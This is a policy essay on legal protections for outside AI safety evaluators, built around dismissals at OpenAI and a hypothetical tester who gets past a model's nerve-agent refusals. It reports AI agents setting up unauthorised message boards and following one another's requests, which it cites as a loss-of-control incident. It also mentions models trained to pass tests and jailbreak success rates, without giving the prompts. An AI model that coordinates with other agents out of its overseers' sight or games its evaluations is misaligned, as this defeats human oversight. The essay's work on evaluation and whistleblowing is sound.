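A non-exhaustive search of news since October 15 found no legal action by the three researchers, but it would have missed a confidential complaint to an agency. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. It is unclear whether the lawsuit covers the dismissals.

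### Why evaluators need staff who will talk

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much evaluators learn from employees. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several told them that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which was before the period OpenAI had allowed the investigators to examine. Another researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed one another's requests. The investigators could not pursue that explanation under the agreed scope, but without the conversation they might not have known to mention it.

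Von Arx made the same point about embedded assessors in the NPR report that Boise State Public Radio republished, saying employees "help you find your blind spots". Evaluators who rely only on files have to know which ones to request, while employees can mention an abandoned test or a disagreement that never reached a final document.

After the dismissals, Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations and it agreed with the letter's recommendations. But the dismissals could frighten employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because staff do not know which conversations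 led to the firings.

The letter therefore asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz considers clear and reasonable rules an important early test, because OpenAI would have said it supported open dialogue whether or not it did. Such rules would also help OpenAI, which has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs and could enforce clear rules more fairly than unwritten ones.

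Anthropic has told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in categories such as model architecture. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive. It names approved employees, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors may ask to speak to more people, and may ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they have learned informally.

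These rules are clearer than what the three researchers say they had, but they make it difficult for an employee to raise a concern in confidence. If an engineer who is not on the approved list wants to tell Apollo that a safety test was misleading, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing it properly. If an approved engineer mentions the problem and Apollo asks OpenAI for a statement, the question may reveal who spoke, especially if only a few people knew about the test.

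California's SB 53 may not protect that engineer either, because an outside evaluator probably isn't eligible to receive a report. She could risk her job by telling the evaluator in her building something she could safely include in a qualifying report to the Attorney General.

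## What a dismissed evaluator can do today, and the rules proposed

When a developer ends an evaluator's contract, her rights come from several laws, most of them written with other people in mind. The following hypothetical case shows how those laws apply.

Ana is a chemist at a California nonprofit that tests models for a large, privately held developer in San Francisco. The developer is subject to SB 53. In a published risk report, it claims that an unreleased model, which its staff already use, refuses every request for help with nerve agents. In early May Ana gets past the refusals in 31 of 50 attempts and judges that the answers would help someone kill hundreds of people. She sends the result to her contact at the developer. Two days later the developer closes the nonprofit's accounts and ends the contract without giving a reason. The claim stays online, and Ana's report is half written.

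The contract resembles the excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025. It makes Ana's results and notes confidential, requires the developer's written approval before publication, and allows disclosures "required by law". The nonprofit signed it, and Ana signed a separate promise to follow its terms.

### Whom Ana may tell

Ana can tell her own managers, whose organisation is a party to the contract. She can probably also write to the developer's board, since a letter to the board keeps the company's information inside the company. She has no access left to lose, whereas Nathan Labenz still had his when he went to a director. The board could correct the claim within days. She can also consult a lawyer under the trade-secret immunity.

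The obvious public authority for Ana to report to is California's Attorney General, who can penalise a developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But no law requires her to report, so her contract's exception for disclosures required by law doesn't apply. SB 53's ban on gag clauses protects "covered employees", and she probably isn't one. Reporting could therefore breach her contract, although a court might refuse to enforce it.

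The contract does less to prevent a report to the SEC. The developer has raised money from investors, some of whom may have relied on the risk report. If Ana tells the SEC about possible securities fraud, Rule 21F-17 forbids the developer to enforce the agreement against her for doing so. Oddly, she has a clearer right to approach the securities regulator than the official who enforces the state's AI safety law. She could report to both, but only the SEC's rule would restrain the developer.

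A dismissed evaluator can submit the public form at California's Office of Emergency Services, but it is of little use to her because her test result is not an incident that harmed anyone. None of these laws protects her if she goes to a journalist.

### What she may hand over

To stay within the trade-secret immunity, Ana should send only what the report needs: the published claim, the model's name and version, the dates and number of her attempts, her message to the developer, and the date it closed the accounts. An official can see from these that the claim is probably false without learning how the company built the model.

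The prompts that worked and the answers they produced are dangerous in themselves, so Ana can tell the official that they exist and offer to show them in a secure setting instead of emailing them. She should also not log in again or ask a friend at the developer to copy files for her, because the immunity protects her when she discloses a secret but does not authorise anyone to use closed accounts or take documents.

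Her notes are now her best evidence because she cannot rerun the test. If the contract requires the nonprofit to return or delete its material, the nonprofit should ask a lawyer what it may keep before deleting anything.

Ana should make the report in her own name. The immunity and Rule 21F-17 both protect individuals, so neither would cover the nonprofit if it sent the same pages in its name.

### Lawsuits and remedies

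If Ana reports in confidence to an official, the developer has no good trade-secret claim against her. It could still sue her or the nonprofit for breach of contract, but it would have to show a loss. The most likely loss from a confidential report is a penalty for the developer's own false statement, and a court would probably be reluctant to make a whistleblower pay for that. The nonprofit might still spend a year's budget on lawyers before it won.

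If Ana published the finding, the developer would be in a much stronger position. It could ask a judge to stop publication, claim damages for lost business and argue that the report revealed trade secrets. It might also sue for defamation, though that claim should fail if the finding is true.

Neither Ana nor the nonprofit that employs her has much of a remedy for losing the contract. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would let her sue the nonprofit if it punished her for going to the Attorney General, but it probably gives her no claim against the developer. The nonprofit can ask for any fees the developer still owes under the contract, though there may be none if it works without payment, as METR does.

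The order of events also hurts Ana. She told the developer about the problem before she told anyone else, as a responsible tester would, and the developer then ended the contract. A law that forbids reprisals only for reports to the government would not help her, because she had not yet made such a report.

### The same case with one fact changed

If the developer had admitted in its risk report that the refusals often fail, it would have made no false claim and perhaps broken no law. The model would be just as dangerous, but Ana would lose most of her protection. The trade-secret immunity and section 1102.5 both require a suspected violation, and the SEC would have no deception to investigate. SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken, but only from covered employees. Ana could describe the danger to an official without technical detail. She could then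 argue that the description contains no trade secret and that public policy forbids enforcing the agreement. She might win on both points, but no statute guarantees it.

If the developer were a listed company, Ana would gain more protection against her own employer than against the developer. Section 806 would bar the nonprofit, as a contractor, from punishing her for reporting what she reasonably believed was shareholder fraud, unless a court found the work too brief to count. Her report to the SEC would be stronger, because she could compare her results with the risks the company describes in its regular filings. She could probably also seek an award, because she was testing a model, not checking whether the company complied with a law. But the developer would not have to announce that it had dropped the nonprofit, because the Form 8-K rule covers only the firm that audits the accounts.

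A listed developer's financial auditor has duties under Section 10A once it learns that an illegal act may have occurred, and it might learn this from a letter from Ana. However, neither the trade-secret immunity nor Rule 21F-17 covers a letter to an accounting firm. She would be safer writing to the developer's audit committee, which is part of the company and oversees that firm.

Ana would be best protected in the European Union. If the nonprofit were in Dublin and its contract were with the developer's Irish subsidiary, she could report the finding to the AI Office as a suspected breach of the AI Act. The developer's contract and trade-secret claims would fail if her report met the Directive's conditions. The Directive also forbids ending a service contract early as a reprisal, and the nonprofit would share her protection because she works for it.

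Even there, the order of events could make it hard for Ana to claim retaliation. She would have to show that her message to the developer was an internal report of a breach, and the developer would call it routine test data. Her case would be stronger if she had also sent the finding through the developer's whistleblowing channel, assuming contractors could use it, and had named the legal duty she thought the company was breaking.

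In the last variation, the nonprofit is the developer's auditor under the Illinois Act in 2028. It would have a legal right to the evidence it needed, but only while it remained the auditor. The false claim would breach the section of the Act that the nonprofit was checking compliance with, so it would belong in the audit report. The developer avoids that report by ending the contract first, and can hire another firm for the same year. Ana could warn the Illinois Attorney General, and she would have the same immunity from trade-secret claims and the same exposure to a contract claim as in California.

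The nonprofit could better protect itself before work begins by insisting on a contract clause requiring it to deliver a signed report of its findings to date whenever the engagement ends. The developer would then arguably have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, though the Act does not settle whether a partial report counts. State officials could usefully clarify this.

### Naming evaluators in whistleblower law

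A whistleblower law that explicitly covers evaluators and their staff would help Ana most. AIWI and CARMA campaign for one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened before SB 53, supports the idea in principle. It concludes that whistleblower protections and safe harbours for third-party evaluators can reveal information that developers do not disclose themselves, but it endorses no particular bill.

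Ganz and Koch propose protecting reports to anyone the whistleblower believes in good faith can fix the problem. Ana's message to her contact would probably qualify, so it would no longer matter that the developer acted before she reached an official. They would also give people who make protected reports immunity from civil and criminal liability, which would defeat the contract claim. Their law would cover people who help an official investigation, for example by explaining how to repeat a test, and people whom a company wrongly suspects of being whistleblowers.

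They add that any agency receiving reports about AI needs technical experts on its staff or available to consult quickly. Without such experts, an official could not tell whether Ana's 31 successes were alarming or trivial.

Developers can object that such a law would protect people who raise false alarms. Evaluators make mistakes and disagree about methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes in a personal capacity that nobody has a settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Ana's case is unusually simple because the developer said that the model refused every request. If it had said only that the risk was "low", she could have reported only a difference of opinion.

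In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had dismissed METR over this disagreement, METR would have had something worth telling a regulator even though nobody had lied.

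The reasonable-belief standard is meant to deal with false alarms. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances, so a chemist would be held to a higher standard than a member of the public. A mistaken report made in confidence also does limited damage, since an official can ask the developer for its side before acting. Developers can reduce mistakes by giving outside evaluators more access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators often get little of these, which can make their work less rigorous.

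Ganz and Koch also cite research suggesting that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, which is a reason to protect them. But the figures are weak evidence of how often a warning about a model would be right, because in fraud cases documents often establish what happened.

### Safe harbour for good-faith research

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that researchers who follow certain conditions will not be punished for their work. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for one in an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they included the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former government adviser. The signatories complained that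 companies' rules against misuse also stop researchers from testing for faults, because a tester who tries to make a model do something harmful may lose her account or face legal action.

01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports that the letter focuses on models the public already uses and on researchers outside the company. According to the letter, developers often enforce their terms without explanation and offer no formal way to justify a test or appeal a suspension. Even without a legal threat, a researcher may avoid a test that could get her account suspended because she needs the account for other work. The letter asked companies for basic protections for good-faith research and fairer access to their models.

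An open letter with more than 200 signatories also came up in the October 2026 argument over publication rights. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that the signatories demanded full independence for reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against sanctions by technology companies. RBC-Ukraine does not date the letter, which may be the 2024 one, since the demands are similar.

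Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for auditing as well as research. To qualify, an auditor would have to follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm done by a careless auditor.

A safe harbour like the 2024 one would not help Ana, because she was testing an unreleased model under contract, but the version that Brundage and colleagues propose might. Their version would also partly answer the objection that evaluators could spread hazardous detail, because Ana would lose her protection if she published the working prompts. But if developers defined the best practices, they could call any unwelcome publication careless.

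### A publication right that outlasts the contract

On October 14, 2026, METR published its own terms for working with developers. Reuters summarises them as private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Ana might have learned from a private interview whether anyone at the developer already knew its claim was false.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes three investigations that METR would like to carry out with developers:

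- an analysis of a company's internal incidents, and of whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment;
- an analysis of whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- a measurement of how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that investigators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

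Two of METR's reviews from that autumn show its terms changing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. For the review published on November 5, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

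METR does not describe either agreement as covering a review that the developer ends halfway, yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any participating company could have withdrawn during the process for any reason. A right to publish that outlasted the contract would address this. Such a right follows naturally from METR's request for timely publication, but no one seems to be advocating for it specifically.

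Such a right could let Ana publish her findings up to the day her access ended, provided she stated what she had been unable to check. The developer would have a fixed period to correct errors and propose redactions. METR did something similar with its *Frontier Risk Report*. It sent companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them this was notice, not a request for approval. It let the companies redact non-public information about themselves, but it noted a redaction only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers could not tell where some supporting details had been removed. A stronger rule would require evaluators to mark every redaction.

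The main objection is that evaluators will leak trade secrets, and attackers do target evaluators. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), most of its services accept logins only from approved devices, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

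These incidents give developers a good reason to demand strong security, but they are a poor argument for silencing evaluators after dismissing them. A thief can steal just as much from an evaluator that never publishes anything, and a right to publish a redacted report would not permit a departing employee to take secrets to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of a team, on the developer's premises and under a stricter agreement.

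*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' own secrets. If a developer knows exactly how an evaluator tests for nerve agents, it can train its next model to pass that test without making the model any safer. So if Ana published her full method to prove that she was right, she might weaken her own future work.

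### A departure notice and a reply

No one in AI appears to advocate a departure notice and right of reply for evaluators, an idea drawn by analogy from finance. The closest proposals are METR's request for openness about access limits and Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of standard terms of engagement, which would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

Under a rule modelled on those in finance, the developer would tell a regulator within a few days that a review had ended and who had ended it. The evaluator would get a copy and could confirm or dispute it. If the developer filed nothing, the evaluator would report the departure. In Ana's case, the developer would have to disclose that she had reported a result contradicting its public claim, even if it had since corrected the claim. Hazardous details and trade secrets would go to the regulator in a confidential annex.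 The law would also have to override her contract, which would otherwise stop her from replying.

In finance, companies often fill such notices with standard phrases, and AI developers would soon do the same. The best remedy is a form that asks for facts instead of reasons. It could ask whether the evaluator had reported a finding that the developer disputed, whether the developer had refused any request for access, and whether a report was unfinished. A developer can describe almost any dismissal as a change of priorities, but it would find it harder to answer "no" falsely to those questions when the evaluator was about to see the form.

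Cotra's argument for publishing evidence applies here. She says that if evaluators explain their evidence and analysis, outsiders can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. A notice without evidence, like Ernst & Young's letter on leaving Supermicro, leaves readers to decide whom to trust. Ana's reply would be far more persuasive if it gave the number of attempts and successes, which it could do without revealing how to make a weapon.

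A notice could be unfair to a developer that had dismissed an evaluator for bad work. After the Hugging Face investigation, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the AI agents he and his colleagues had relied on for analysis often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The reviewers disclosed this weakness, but a less careful evaluator might not. The developer would therefore need space on the form to explain its criticism. Requiring a notice at the end of every engagement, including the many that end on good terms, would also help, because notices filed only after disputes would look like accusations.

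### A public body to oversee auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke the accreditation of auditors who didn't meet them. They also want the people who evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme with several levels of certification.

This body would supervise auditors, not developers. If the nonprofit had deleted Ana's finding to keep the contract, the body could punish the nonprofit, but it could not make the developer rehire an auditor that had refused to delete it. It could still help by requiring every accredited auditor to insist on certain contract terms, such as the right to deliver an unfinished report. A developer that rejected those terms could not hire an accredited auditor.

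A public body could also assign auditors to developers, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient firm or dismissing a strict one. Even finance does not require this, since listed companies choose their own auditors, and the idea has no clear advocate in AI. Brundage and colleagues ask only for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a government-run assessment, which would also take the choice of assessor away from developers.

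All of these proposals would need funding. Venkatasubramanian, now a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model and that it is unclear who will fund their work. Developers could pay a levy to the public body, which would pay the auditors. That would weaken the financial link between developers and auditors, but the body would need enough technical staff to recognise a bad audit, and more people would see the developers' secrets.

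### Less access, and too few evaluators

Developers could respond to any of these rules by letting fewer outsiders in, since most reviews are still voluntary. OpenAI's November agreements show how much a developer can hold back even after promising openness. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can see only the models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance, and can speak only to approved researchers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

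Anthropic's dealings with METR suggest that evaluators can gain access and publication rights together. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed what they wrote. For the November 5 review, METR also had extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could only redact the text. But this evidence comes from one company, which had recently made a public promise of independent review. It could return to the older terms if competitors offered their evaluators less.

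An evaluator that demands stronger rights on its own is most at risk of being replaced, because the developer can turn to another that asks for less. If a law or an accreditation body gave every evaluator the same rights, the developer would gain nothing by switching. A developer's threat to withhold access is weakest where the law requires a review, as Illinois will from 2028.

The shortage of evaluators makes this harder. According to CNBC, developers rely on a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so if those companies decided it was too willing to go to regulators, it could lose access to much of the industry at once. METR would survive financially. It depends on donations, refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, and said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million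 in six months. But donations would not give it access to unreleased models, and a commercial firm that lost the same clients would also lose its income.

A duty to report certain findings might protect a small group of evaluators better than permission to report them. If reporting is optional, a developer can ask how often an evaluator has reported its clients and hire one that reports less. The developer has less reason to prefer one evaluator over another if all of them must report the same findings, and an evaluator that reports can truthfully say it had no choice. Section 10A puts financial auditors in this position. For AI evaluators, the idea is again only an analogy from finance, and no one appears to be proposing it. It could also fail if evaluators avoided the conclusions that trigger the duty, as may have happened under Section 10A.
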